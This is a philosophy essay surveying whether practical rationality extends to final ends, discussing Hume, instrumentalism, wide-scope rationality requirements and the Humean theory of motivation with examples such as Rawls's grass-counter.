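# Whether practical rationality extends to the choice of final ends

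## What is being asked when we ask whether reason can choose final ends?

Practical reason is the capacity to work out, by reflection, what to do. Nearly everyone agrees that it covers the choice of means. Someone who intends to catch a train, knows that this means leaving now, and stays on the sofa has gone wrong by their own standards. Philosophers disagree about whether practical reason also covers final ends, the things people want for their own sake. The question is whether someone who has all the relevant facts, and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what they want, could still be mistaken in wanting it.

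Instrumentalists deny that reason can choose final ends. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines their doctrine as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends cannot. He allows one exception, for cases where having a certain end affects how far we attain our ends overall. Otherwise, on this view, reason does not require anyone to pursue one thing rather than another.

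The dispute concerns final ends, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent pursues instrumental ends for what they lead to, as most people pursue money. Many ends are both, as when people value their friends for themselves but are also glad of their help with moving house. A rough test of whether an end is final is whether you would still want it if nothing further came of it. Instrumental ends are easy to criticise because they can fail to bring about what the agent wants them for. If money will not buy what you wanted it for, there is no longer any point in wanting it. An end cannot be criticised in this way insofar as it is pursued for its own sake.

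In a well-known example from *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, so mathematics is a means for him and counting grass is his end. Rawls admits that such a man would surprise us and that we would try other explanations first. Perhaps something in his early life gave him an aversion to company, and he counts to keep people away. In that case, counting would be a means too. But if he simply enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls concludes that a rational plan of life for him centres on counting grass, and that this makes it good for him.

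Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that would be rational for that person. He also believes, as a matter of psychology, that people generally prefer activities that draw on more of their abilities, such as chess over checkers. He uses the grass-counter for the fairly narrow purpose of showing that the definition would hold even if the psychology were false. So his verdict is about what is good for the man, given that he cannot change. One could accept it and still think the man is blind to nearly everything worth caring about. Because the man enjoys counting, someone who thinks pleasure is worth having can find something to be said for it, which would be much harder if he counted joylessly.

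The main schools disagree about whether the man goes wrong in wanting to count grass. A Humean, following the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, says that he can be irrational in counting badly or in getting in the way of other things he wants, but never in wanting to count. A Kantian says that willing anything at all commits him to principles that bind every rational agent, including moral principles, so he may count grass only within limits that do not depend on what he wants. A realist says that there are facts about what is worth wanting that do not depend on him, and that if counting grass is worth as little as it seems, he is failing to respond to reasons to want something else.

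### Reasons, motives and coherence

How odd the realist and Kantian answers seem depends partly on what one takes reasoning to be. On a familiar picture, theoretical reason finds out and explains what is the case, while practical reason settles what ought to be done. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, think there is arguably a better way to draw the distinction, on which theoretical reasoning is also about what one ought to do in a sense, namely what one ought to believe, and proceeds by weighing reasons, which in this case are mostly pieces of evidence. The familiar picture has reason dealing with facts, so it seems that final ends could only come from outside it. But if people forming beliefs are already subject to standards they did not invent, it is less strange to suppose that people choosing ends are too. This removes one quick reason for thinking that there could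 be no such standards for ends, though it does not show that they exist.

Practical reasoning also has to produce an intention or an action, and it can fail at that last step. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to writing their conference paper. This is traditionally called *akrasia* or weakness of will. It shows that what a person has reason to do can differ from what moves them, and philosophers distinguish the two as normative and motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* adopts T. M. Scanlon's description of a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. A motivating reason is one for which somebody acts. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of standing on someone's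 foot. There is a normative reason for you to get off, but your motivating reason for staying put is that you want to hurt them. If you are drunk, your drunkenness may explain why you thought this a good way of hurting them, but it is not a reason of either kind.

"Rational" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity causes more trouble. Suppose you intend to buy groceries today, believe that to do so you must get on your bike now, and do not intend to get on your bike. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* uses this as a standard case of structural irrationality, in which a person's attitudes clash with one another. An observer can see the clash without knowing your circumstances or having a view about whether groceries are worth buying. You could resolve it by getting on the bike or by giving up on the groceries. By contrast, when people call a man irrational for betting his life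 savings on a horse, they mean that he failed to respond to strong reasons against it, which is a failure of substantive rationality. They need not suspect any clash among his attitudes.

Kiesewetter and Worsnip trace the modern interest in this distinction partly to a 1983 book by Stephen Darwall, and they adapt an example from it. Jo intends to kill Jay as violently as possible and believes this requires a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one. Jo is incoherent, even by Jo's own standards. Darwall argues that this doesn't show Jo has any reason to use a cleaver, because Jo could remove the incoherence completely by dropping the plan to kill Jay. The case therefore doesn't support the general claim that people's reasons come from whatever ends they have adopted.

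The grass-counter, as Rawls describes him, is coherent. He wants to count grass, he earns the money that lets him do it, and he does it. If he is open to rational criticism, it must be for failing to respond to reasons, unless a Kantian can show that being an agent brings further commitments that conflict with his life. Some philosophers, John Broome among them, reserve the word "rationality" for coherence alone. Asked whether it is irrational to devote one's life to counting grass, someone who uses the word this way can say "no" and then add that there is overwhelming reason not to do it. A realist who uses the word more broadly will say "yes" and mean much the same thing. It therefore helps to ask two questions, which a person can answer differently: whether coherence rules out any final ends, and whether there are reasons for or against final ends that do not come from the agent's desires.

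### Three claims that go by Hume's name

Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, observes that philosophers use the title "Humean" for some quite distinct views, and that people who accept the title disagree a good deal among themselves. Three of these views matter here:

- The Humean theory of motivation is a claim about psychology: no belief moves anyone to act without a separate desire.
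- The desire-based theory of reasons is a claim about what counts in favour of what: an agent's normative reasons all depend on the agent's desires.
- Instrumentalism is a claim about rationality: it consists only in serving given ends well, so no final end is irrational in itself.

Whether Hume himself held all of them is a further matter, and scholars have long argued over it.

To see that they are separate, suppose a child falls into a pond in the park where the grass-counter is at work. He sees it happen and knows he could wade in, but he has no desire that a rescue would serve, and it does not occur to him that he ought to help. He goes on counting. Three imaginary philosophers could say different things about him.

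Ruth accepts only the claim about motivation. She says that knowing the child is drowning will not get the man into the water, because he lacks any suitable desire. But she thinks the child's life still gives him a decisive reason to wade in, even though he cannot be moved by it, and that he is irrational to ignore it.

Omar accepts only the claim about reasons. A rescue would get the man nothing he wants, so he has no reason to attempt one. Omar also thinks that beliefs can move people without the help of desires. If the man had believed (wrongly, on Omar's theory) that he had a reason to help, that belief alone might have led him to attempt the rescue. Finally, Omar thinks that rationality requires more than efficiency. Suppose the man cared for their own sake about children in the north half of the park and not at all about those in the south half, while seeing no difference between them.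 Omar would call this pattern incoherent and therefore irrational, but would add that the man had no reason to change it. These views are an odd combination, but they are consistent.

Lena accepts only instrumentalism. She thinks that the child's life gives the man a reason regardless of what he wants, and that recognising this reason could have moved him without the help of any desire. But by "rational" she means good at serving one's ends, and he is very good at that. She would therefore say that he was callous and acted against the balance of reasons, but not that he was irrational.

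Others have made parts of this point without using the pond example. Holton notes that someone who believes all normative reasons rest on desires can still allow that a person has a reason that does not motivate them, because they have not realised that the act would satisfy the desire. The grass-counter, for example, may not know about a superb lawn one street away. *'Humean' Rationality, Morality, and Reasons for Action* (1988), a dissertation, takes a position close to Lena's. It defends the instrumental view of practical reason but denies that this view entails that all reasons have their source in desires, or that it presupposes a desire among the causes of every action.

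The claims are easy to confuse because an appealing argument connects them. According to this argument, only desires move people, so reasons must rest on desires if they are to move anyone. Since being rational is a matter of responding to reasons, it then comes down to serving one's desires. The step from motivation to reasons assumes that nothing can be a reason for a person unless it could move that person as he or she already is. The step from reasons to rationality assumes that rationality is only responsiveness to reasons, which Broome and others deny. Both assumptions may be defensible, but until someone defends them, an argument that beliefs cannot move us by themselves leaves open whether the grass-counter has reason to want something better.

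### Aristotle's remark, Weber's distinction and present opinion

The idea that people reason from ends they did not choose by reasoning is much older than Hume. Aristotle writes in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "We deliberate not about ends but about how to achieve ends." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and works backwards from it until he reaches something he can do, as a geometer does when analysing a construction.

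On a quick reading, that is instrumentalism, but many scholars have tried to show that Aristotle meant something else. Their case rests on the Greek phrase *ta pros ta telē*. Translators often render it as "means", but it is more literally "the things toward the ends", which could include settling what would count as achieving the end. On Aristotle's account, happiness is made up of such goods as health, friendship and honour, so a person deliberating about these would in effect be deliberating about what happiness consists in. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, supports this reading with Aristotle's remark that choices discriminate between characters better than actions do. He thinks this makes sense only if a person's choices reflect some conception of the end, which in a bad person will be a misconception.

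Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, replies that Aristotle meant literally that we do not deliberate about ends. He repeatedly distinguishes ends from the things toward them, in several works, and this distinction would disappear if deliberating about the things toward an end included deliberating about what the end is. She also notes that when he discusses inquiry into happiness he uses verbs meaning "examine", "search for" or "define", and never the verb for "deliberate". On her reading, deliberation is only the part of reasoning that deals with practical matters in our power. Our ultimate ends are not in our power, because nature sets them, but we can still think about and come to understand them.

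The evidence from vocabulary seems hard to dismiss. But the dispute matters less here than the two sides' agreement that Aristotle applies reason to ends. Cammack's reading is a useful warning about the word "choose", because we might be able to use reason to judge whether an end is worth pursuing even if nobody ever picks a final end from a list of options.

The sociologist Max Weber popularized a related contrast. In instrumentally rational action (*zweckrational*), a person calculates means and consequences. In value-rational action (*wertrational*), a person acts from a conscious conviction that something is worth doing for its own sake, whatever the outcome, like a pacifist who refuses to fight even though refusing will not shorten the war. Weber was classifying how people act, and he did not mean that anyone's values were correct. Wallace and Kiesewetter use the term "instrumental"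 for what remains of practical reason if the world contains no objective values, namely fitting means to ends that human psychology supplies.

That slimmed-down conception has had great influence outside philosophy. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, calls Humeanism the theory to beat, and thinks that some form of it underlies the accounts of rationality that predominate in the social and behavioural sciences and in decision theory. Among philosophers it is a minority view. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, and 888 of them answered a question on practical reason. Respondents could endorse more than one option, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures:

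| View of practical reason | Accept or lean towards | Endorse this option alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotelian | 38.74% | 34.35% |
| Humean | 30.63% | 28.27% |
| Kantian | 18.92% | 15.88% |
| Other | 21.51% | not applicable |

Another 249 respondents skipped the question or did not know the subject well enough to answer. The question offered only the labels, with no separate option for realists, so Ruth, Omar and Lena could each have honestly ticked "Humean".

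## Does the view that reason only serves desires hold together?

Instrumentalists usually trace their view to "Of the influencing motives of the will", a short section of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume attacks the common view that reason and passion compete for control of a person, and that virtue lies in following reason. By "passions" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions like anger and fear. He argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion. He gives two arguments, and the second does not depend on the first.

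### Hume's two arguments

The first argument begins with a list of what reasoning can do. It can trace relations among ideas, as in mathematics, or it can discover matters of fact, which for practical purposes means finding out what causes what. From there Hume argues roughly as follows:

1. Mathematical reasoning affects our actions only by helping us judge causes and effects. A merchant totals his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.
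2. Judgements about causes and effects influence us only if we care about the cause or the effect. If you are indifferent both to coffee and to staying awake, learning that coffee keeps people awake will not send you to the kettle.
3. So reasoning alone never produces an action.
4. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and an impulse of that kind would have produced an action if it had been working alone.
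5. So reasoning cannot oppose a passion either.

Reason, he concludes, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume's argument is weakest in its opening list of what reason can discover. His rationalist opponents believed that reason could also discover that some things are worth doing, and he leaves this off the list here without showing that it doesn't belong. The argument also doesn't support his claim that reason "ought only" to serve the passions, because its steps are about what moves people. Even if every step is correct, the grass-counter at the pond could have a reason to wade in that doesn't move him.

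Hume's second argument starts from the premise that something can be contrary to reason only by misrepresenting how things are, as a false belief does. He calls a passion an "original existence", not a copy of anything. Being angry, he says, is no more about something else than being thirsty, ill or over five feet tall. He concludes that no passion can be contrary to reason.

Hume held that anger is no more about anything than a person's height is. This seems wrong. If you are angry with your brother for breaking a bowl, your anger is about him and the bowl, and it ought to fade when you learn that the cat did it. Hume could reply that the mistake lies in the belief that comes with the anger. His defenders can also repair the argument by saying that a desire may be about something without presenting it as true, as when you want the bowl to be whole.

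The repair saves the claim that desires cannot be false, but Hume needs more than that, because being unreasonable is different from being false even for beliefs. Someone who expects rain because of a horoscope is unreasonable even if it rains, while a juror who trusts excellent but misleading evidence reasonably believes something false. We mostly assess beliefs by how well the available considerations support them. That desires are neither true nor false doesn't settle whether considerations could support or undermine them in a similar way, which is the question in dispute.

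Hume's best-known example belongs to this second argument. He says it is not contrary to reason for someone to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He says the same of a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, and of one who prefers what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. None of the three need have made a false judgement. The passage does not defend selfishness, since the second man is absurdly generous and the third harms only himself.

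Hume isn't recommending these preferences. He thinks reason can neither justify nor condemn a preference that involves no false judgement, so it doesn't support the ordinary preference for a scratched finger over the end of the world either. He also thinks readers feel sure that reason must object because some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. Our horror at these preferences may well come from such a passion, but this explanation gives us reason to class the horror as a passion only if the earlier arguments have already persuaded us.

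### Did Hume think that reason requires taking the means?

Most modern Humeans would disagree with Hume about the man who chooses his own ruin. Hume does not call this choice unreasonable, so long as the man has his facts right. But as Niko Kolodny and John Brunero point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), the choice can be unreasonable on a desire-based theory if it frustrates what the man most wants.

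An example of John Broome's, which Kolodny and Brunero use against Hume, widens the gap. A hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that the only way out is through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames reach him. He seems clearly instrumentally irrational, yet he passes Hume's test because he has made no mistake about causes and effects. The test also counts some people as irrational who are not. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) describes someone who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. She is mistaken about the facts, but there is nothing wrong with her will.

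Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard conclude that Hume was not an instrumentalist but a sceptic about practical reason as a whole, who denied that reason requires us even to take the means to our ends. Millgram's dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, traces Hume's position to his background views about mental content, which fits the second argument's emphasis on representation. Hume's wording also supports this reading. He says that when a passion rests on a mistaken judgement, strictly only the judgement is unreasonable. He also says that once we see that some means will not work, we stop wanting to take them. That reads like a description of how people behave rather than a rule that the hotel guest has broken.

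Korsgaard takes Hume to identify a person's ends with whatever the person actually does. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts this reading because Hume says in one passage that we sometimes choose means insufficient for our ends. The passage shows that Hume distinguished ends from results. But it describes people who deceive themselves about causes and effects, so it doesn't show that Hume allowed for the guest, who isn't deceiving himself about anything.

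Kieran Setiya also objected to the sceptical reading in a 2004 paper. One reason for caution is that Hume uses "reason" to name a faculty that discovers truth and falsehood, so conduct that does not offend against that faculty may still fall short of a standard we would now call rational. Hume offers a candidate for such a standard in strength of mind, the virtue of a person whose calm passions prevail over the violent ones. A guest who stayed put out of panic would lack this virtue, but it is harder to say how Hume should judge a guest who sings.

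### A rule that binds whatever one wants

Modern instrumentalists generally want to say that the guest is irrational, so they need a rule that he has broken, such as "take the means to your ends". Finlay (2009), in *Against all reason*, describes the challenge that Thomas Nagel, Hampton and Korsgaard have based on this rule. The rule is supposed to bind people whatever they desire, so its authority cannot come from any particular desire. But then instrumentalists already accept one norm that does not depend on desires, and they need a principled reason to reject others.

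This argument works against anyone who rejects moral or prudential requirements merely because they are independent of desire. It doesn't establish any of those requirements, since a person who accepts one such norm can still ask for evidence of a second. Finlay's response is more drastic. *Against All Reason* argues that no version of the supposed rule is both reasonable to expect people to meet and possible for them to violate. Kolodny and Brunero list Finlay among those who think it impossible to will an end without willing the means. On that view, the guest never really intended to live. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, finds this plausible only for the simplest ends. If I don't reach for the glass on my desk, perhaps I don't intend to drink from it now. But we can see most ends in many ways, including guilt and inner conflict, so someone can have an end and fail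 to act on it.

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, goes further than the challenge Finlay describes, arguing that if no ends were required of us, nothing could require us to take the means to our ends. According to Hubin, her argument depends on what an instrumentalist means by a person's "ends". If they are whatever the person in fact pursues, nobody can fail to pursue them, and the rule that we should take the means to our ends guides no one. Korsgaard's 1999 lecture gives the example of being told "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth". If this means only that you would be moved to go once you understood the benefits, it is a prediction rather than a recommendation.

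The instrumentalist has to separate people's ends from their conduct. One way is to say that their ends are what they have reason to want, which openly gives up instrumentalism. The other is to say that their ends are what they really want, as opposed to what tempts them at the moment. But then, Korsgaard says, the instrumentalist must add that people ought to do what they really want, and instrumental reasoning could not supply that requirement.

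People can break the rule that they should do what serves their desires. Hubin describes Amelia, who wants to avoid fights with her overbearing mother but keeps saying things that start them. We can see that her actions conflict with her desires without a theory of which ends are worthwhile. This doesn't explain why she ought to do what she wants. Even so, Korsgaard's conclusion that some ends must be required seems too strong. Learning the cello may be worth doing even if no one is required to do it. If we have reason to take the means to an end because the end is worth having, it would be enough that some ends are worth having, even if none were required.

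### The thousand gloves

An example shows more directly why one might think the worth of ends matters. Suppose Marta decides on a whim to own a thousand left-hand gloves. She doesn't like gloves, won't sell or display them, and expects no fun from collecting them. She knows she will reach a thousand only if she sets her alarm tonight for four o'clock to be first at a warehouse clearance.

Suppose someone decides on a whim to do something pointless that requires getting up at four. She had no reason to get up then before she made the decision. But if anyone who intends an end ought to take the necessary means, she now ought to set the alarm. Her decision has apparently given her a reason to lose half a night's sleep. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) calls this an illegitimate form of bootstrapping, since it would let people create reasons by an act of will. The results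 are worse when the end is worse, since the same rule implies that Jo, in Darwall's example, ought to use the cleaver on Jay.

An instrumentalist might reply that only wants provide reasons, not intentions, and that people can't usually decide what to want as they can decide what to intend. This stops people from creating reasons at will, but pointless wants still support whatever would satisfy them. Raz quotes a principle of James Dreier's, on which someone who desires a thing and believes that a certain act will get it ought to do that act. On this principle, if Marta has a pointless craving for gloves, she ought to set the alarm after all.

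Broome and R. Jay Wallace offer a different cure, which is to be careful about what the word "ought" governs. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the rule:

- On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend the means, then you ought to intend the means.
- On the wide-scope reading, you ought to avoid a certain combination: intending the end, believing that you will achieve it only if you intend the means, and not intending the means.

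Under the wide-scope rule, Marta must set the alarm, give up the gloves or change her mind about what the plan requires, but any of the three will do. So she can break the rule by going to bed still intending to own the gloves and with no intention of setting the alarm, but the rule doesn't imply that she ought to get up at four.

One of several objections that Kolodny and Brunero collect in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* is that Marta might be unable to give up either her obsession or her belief about the sale. Setting the alarm would then be her only way of complying with the wide-scope requirement. If people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, she ought to set it, and the bootstrapping problem returns. A defender can question that principle. In Kolodny and Brunero's example, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and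 can do so only if he accepts the commission, but he would almost certainly accept and then write nothing. Perhaps he ought not to accept. Michael Bratman suggests instead that the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, and doesn't apply when a person cannot revise an end. Brunero answers that someone who doesn't know her end is fixed may still deliberate carefully about the means, which looks like self-governance.

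Another of Raz's objections rests on the principle that people have reason to do whatever would bring them into line with the reasons that apply to them. If Marta has reason either to set the alarm or to drop her plan, then she has some reason to set the alarm, because that would be one way of complying. Broome replied that you can avoid feeling hungry this afternoon by eating lunch or by killing yourself, but avoiding hunger surely gives you no reason to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz (2005) stands by the principle, saying that there may be such a reason, but one so heavily outweighed that it would be odd to mention it. But, as Mark Schroeder pointed out, a wide-scope theorist can then also accept that Marta has a negligible reason to set the alarm.

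Another complaint is that the wide-scope rule treats all ways of complying alike. Marta could satisfy it by talking herself into believing that the gloves will arrive by post, which seems a worse response than getting up or abandoning her goal.

None of these objections seems decisive to me, but we still need to explain why anyone should satisfy the wide-scope rule. Raz reports that by the end of 2005 Broome no longer held that we ought to intend the means we believe necessary to our ends. According to Daoust, Broome was still convinced in 2013 that requirements of coherence have authority over us, but could not find a satisfactory argument for this.

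The wide-scope rule partly supports each side in the dispute with Korsgaard. It binds everyone whatever they want, so an instrumentalist who adopts it has conceded the point that Finlay reports. But it would bind even if no ends were worthwhile. Marta's plan has no merit, and she can comply by forgetting about gloves. Korsgaard would say that this misses what willing involves, because to will an end is to commit oneself to it as good in some way. Wallace objects that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good. Even if he is wrong, a person can take an end to be good when it isn't.

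### Can the rule do without a foundation?

Hubin tries to defend instrumentalism without giving the rule any deeper support. He sees behind Korsgaard's worry three claims that cannot all stand if practical reason endorses anything:

- Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
- Ends pass on reasons to means only if there are reasons for the ends.
- Ends are beyond rational assessment in themselves.

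Critics think the instrumentalist must give up the first or the third. Hubin instead gives up the second, and uses the philosophy of law to explain how. Legal positivists hold that human activity alone makes law, and that a statute is valid if it derives in the right way from a more basic law. This chain must end somewhere. Hans Kelsen thought we have to presuppose that the most basic norm is valid. H. L. A. Hart replied that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, because we use it to decide whether other rules are valid. Similarly, nobody needs to show that the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length. Hubin thinks an agent's ultimate ends work like Hart's basic rule. They are brute facts about the agent's psychology, and for an action to be rationally advisable is just for it to stand in the right relation to them.

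This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it limits what the view claims, as Hubin openly acknowledges. Calling an action rationally advisable for Marta means only that it promotes her ends, and a person can accept that it does and still ask what Marta should do. Hubin says he would urge people whose fundamental values are those of the Nazi party to act against the reasons they have in this sense. A realist can agree with all of this. Hubin's claim that no ultimate end is irrational in itself describes how one kind of assessment works. He explicitly leaves room for other kinds, and denies only that they are assessments of rational advisability.

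Dreier wants something stronger, and looks for it in a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles offers a Tortoise two premises from which a conclusion plainly follows. The Tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still won't draw the conclusion. More premises will not help, because he is unwilling to infer anything from them.

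Now suppose that Marta still wants her gloves but refuses to take any step towards getting them. Giving her the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires wouldn't help, because she would have to take means to that end too, and she refuses to take any. Peter Railton concludes that our commitment to instrumental rationality cannot be just one more end, which we could drop at will. Dreier goes further and thinks that instrumental reasons are the only ultimate ones, because a person who made no inferences from ends to means could not respond to reasons of any kind.

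Kolodny and Brunero explain why this doesn't follow. Even if nobody can act on reasons without being able to fit means to ends, that doesn't determine which reasons there are. Someone who believes that a drowning child gives everybody a reason to wade in can agree that a person incapable of taking means would never get into the water. Troy Jollimore compares this with belief, where the available evidence may give the Tortoise reason to accept a conclusion even if he refuses to infer anything. Railton's more modest claim also faces a problem because, as Ralph Wedgwood points out, a sceptic can treat instrumental rationality as an ability she has and still ask why she should use it.

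Korsgaard uses a similar regress against realists. If it is simply a fact that one ought to be coherent, she asks, why should anyone apply that fact to their own actions? A realist can answer that the fact is already about how one ought to act. Someone who grants that they ought to do something and then asks whether that bears on what to do hasn't understood what they granted.

### Is there any such rule?

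Raz thinks that both sides have been arguing about something that does not exist. He accepts that there are reasons to take means, but he thinks they come from reasons for what the means lead to, whether or not the agent has adopted it as an end. In his example, Annabel cares only about her career, so feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends. She still has reason to feed the child, and therefore reason to buy food. Marta, by contrast, has no reason to set her alarm.

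Raz explains the fault we notice in people who don't pursue their own ends as a malfunction of their general ability to respond to what they see as reasons. Suppose one teacher believes she ought to care about her teaching but doesn't, through weakness of will. She has failed to adopt an end. Another teacher does care, but can't bring herself to write the comments on essays that she thinks are essential. Only the second is instrumentally irrational in the usual sense, yet both seem to have the same weakness. Raz concludes that no separate set of standards governs the step from ends to means.

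He doesn't deny that adopting an end can make a difference. Today's marathon matters more to someone trying to run one every day in August than to someone merely curious. But he agrees with Korsgaard that ends have this effect only if they were worth adopting.

Kolodny also denies that there is any reason to be coherent as such. On his account, when we call Marta irrational, we are drawing her attention to what she already believes. If she thinks the gloves are worth the trouble, by her own judgement she ought to set the alarm, and if she doesn't, she ought to drop the plan. The demand to be coherent seems authoritative to her because her own judgements do, and those judgements may be mistaken.

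Both accounts leave something out. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, accepts that taking the means is part of functioning well as an agent, but thinks this doesn't capture the full normative significance of the instrumental principle. When we point out an incoherence to people, we seem to be telling them to do something about it, not just evaluating their performance. The difficulty for Kolodny's view is a case in which a woman intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the murder. She has defied her own judgement about what to do, yet her attitudes now fit together better in one respect than they did before, and it is hard to explain on Kolodny's account what she got right.

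Raz's second argument is that people often have ends without intending any means, and that this is no failing. A smoker may know that his only hope is to stop altogether, and still be working up the courage to form the intention. But a careful version of the rule applies only to someone who believes that success depends on forming the intention now. Marta and the guest on the windowsill believe this, but the smoker doesn't.

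### How much instrumentalism is left

I think the guest really is incoherent, and that a wide-scope rule describes the incoherence better than the alternatives do. A person can accept that rule and still hold that no final end is irrational in itself, so instrumentalism doesn't refute itself. But Kolodny and Brunero mention other ways people can be incoherent besides failing to take the means to their ends. They can intend two things that they believe can't both happen, or fail to intend what they believe they ought to do. If the grass-counter came to believe that he ought to spend his life on something better, and formed no intention to do so, he would be incoherent in the second way however efficiently he counted. Instrumentalists have to either exclude this kind of irrationality from their account or broaden "serving one's ends" to include it.

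Hampton and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that reasons to take means raise the same metaphysical worries as reasons to have ends. The view therefore also loses an advantage that many people thought it had, which was that it relied only on reasons that fit easily into a scientific picture of the world. Hubin can avoid the worries by treating claims about rational advisability as descriptions of how actions relate to an agent's ends, but such descriptions give no ground for denying that some ends are worth more than others. Denying that requires a separate argument, and the usual one is that beliefs about what is worth wanting could never move anyone to act.

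## Can a belief move someone to act without a desire?

Hume did not include discovering that something is worth doing among the things reason can achieve. Modern Humeans try to show that such a discovery could not move anyone by itself, because beliefs and desires have different functions. They usually start from an example in G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be silly to correct it by changing the list to "margarine". But if the detective records the margarine as "butter", the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

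Later philosophers used the two lists as models for two kinds of mental state. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they should match the world, while desires are like the shopping list because people try to make the world match them. John Searle did most to popularise the name "direction of fit" for this contrast. In the passage, Anscombe wrote about intentions and orders and did not mention desires. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that this difference matters a good deal.

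### Smith's argument from goals

The best-known argument from direction of fit to the Humean theory of motivation comes from Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. It has three steps:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

On Smith's view, anyone with a motivating reason has a desire. Suppose you take an umbrella because you believe it will rain and that an umbrella will keep you dry. Someone who loves getting soaked could share both beliefs and leave the umbrella at home. On this view, your motivating reason must also include a desire to stay dry.

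Smith supports the third step by describing how beliefs and desires behave, since the metaphor of fitting is not enough. Let p be any proposition, such as that the kitchen is clean. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p. A desire that p tends to survive the same perception and disposes the person to make p true. If you believe that the kitchen is clean and then see a sink full of dirty dishes, you stop believing it. If you want the kitchen to be clean, you still want that after seeing the dishes, and you may wash them.

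### Does the definition work?

In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001), Sobel and Copp object to the word "perception" in Smith's definition. If you perceive that the road is wet, you believe that it is wet. So if Smith means perceiving that not-p, he is using belief to explain what belief is. His phrase "a perception with the content that not p" avoids this, because you can have such a perception and think it is an illusion. But then the definition gives the wrong result for experienced drivers, who often see what look like puddles ahead on a hot day and have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could require that people take the perception as evidence, but to take something as evidence is already to have a belief about it.

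Sobel and Copp give three more cases. Fred is sure that it won't rain, though he admits that the black clouds make it look as if it will. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could change his mind. Sue, a fair-weather fan, wants the 49ers to win but stops wanting this when they start to lose. It would be absurd to conclude that Fred and Jim merely have wishes, or that Sue merely has a belief about the score. In a simpler case from Frost, I want a car to be red now, but when I see that it is blue, I may well give up that desire, even if I start wanting someone to paint it.

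Smith did say he was speaking roughly, and a tendency can exist without always showing itself. This helps with Fred, who might give up his belief in a heavy enough downpour, but it doesn't help with the drivers or Jim. Elsewhere Smith suggests that a desire may show itself in a willingness to buy tickets in a lottery whose prize is the desired thing. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants her team to beat its opponents in a real contest, so nobody could satisfy her by giving the team a win as a prize.

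Lloyd Humberstone offers Smith a better defence against the charge of circularity, namely that Smith was never trying to analyse the concept of belief. Sobel and Copp think he was, since he presents his account as an answer to the question of what a desire is. But a Humean argument may not need an analysis. People usually stop believing that the kitchen is clean when they come to believe that it isn't, but they often go on wanting it to be clean. This describes a difference between belief and desire, even though it can't explain belief to someone who lacks the concept.

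Humberstone's own account replaces tendencies with intentions about one's own attitudes. Someone who believes that p intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who wants p intends that p should come about, given that they want it. In his notation, where B stands for believing, W for wanting, and the condition follows the stroke, these are:

- Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)
- Intend (p / Wp)

Frost objects that people can disown their desires. A man who has given up smoking may badly want a cigarette but have no intention of getting one. Humberstone admits that "intend" is therefore the wrong word, but does not supply the right one. His account also explains what is special about desires in terms of another state of the same general kind, so it helps only if we already understand that kind.

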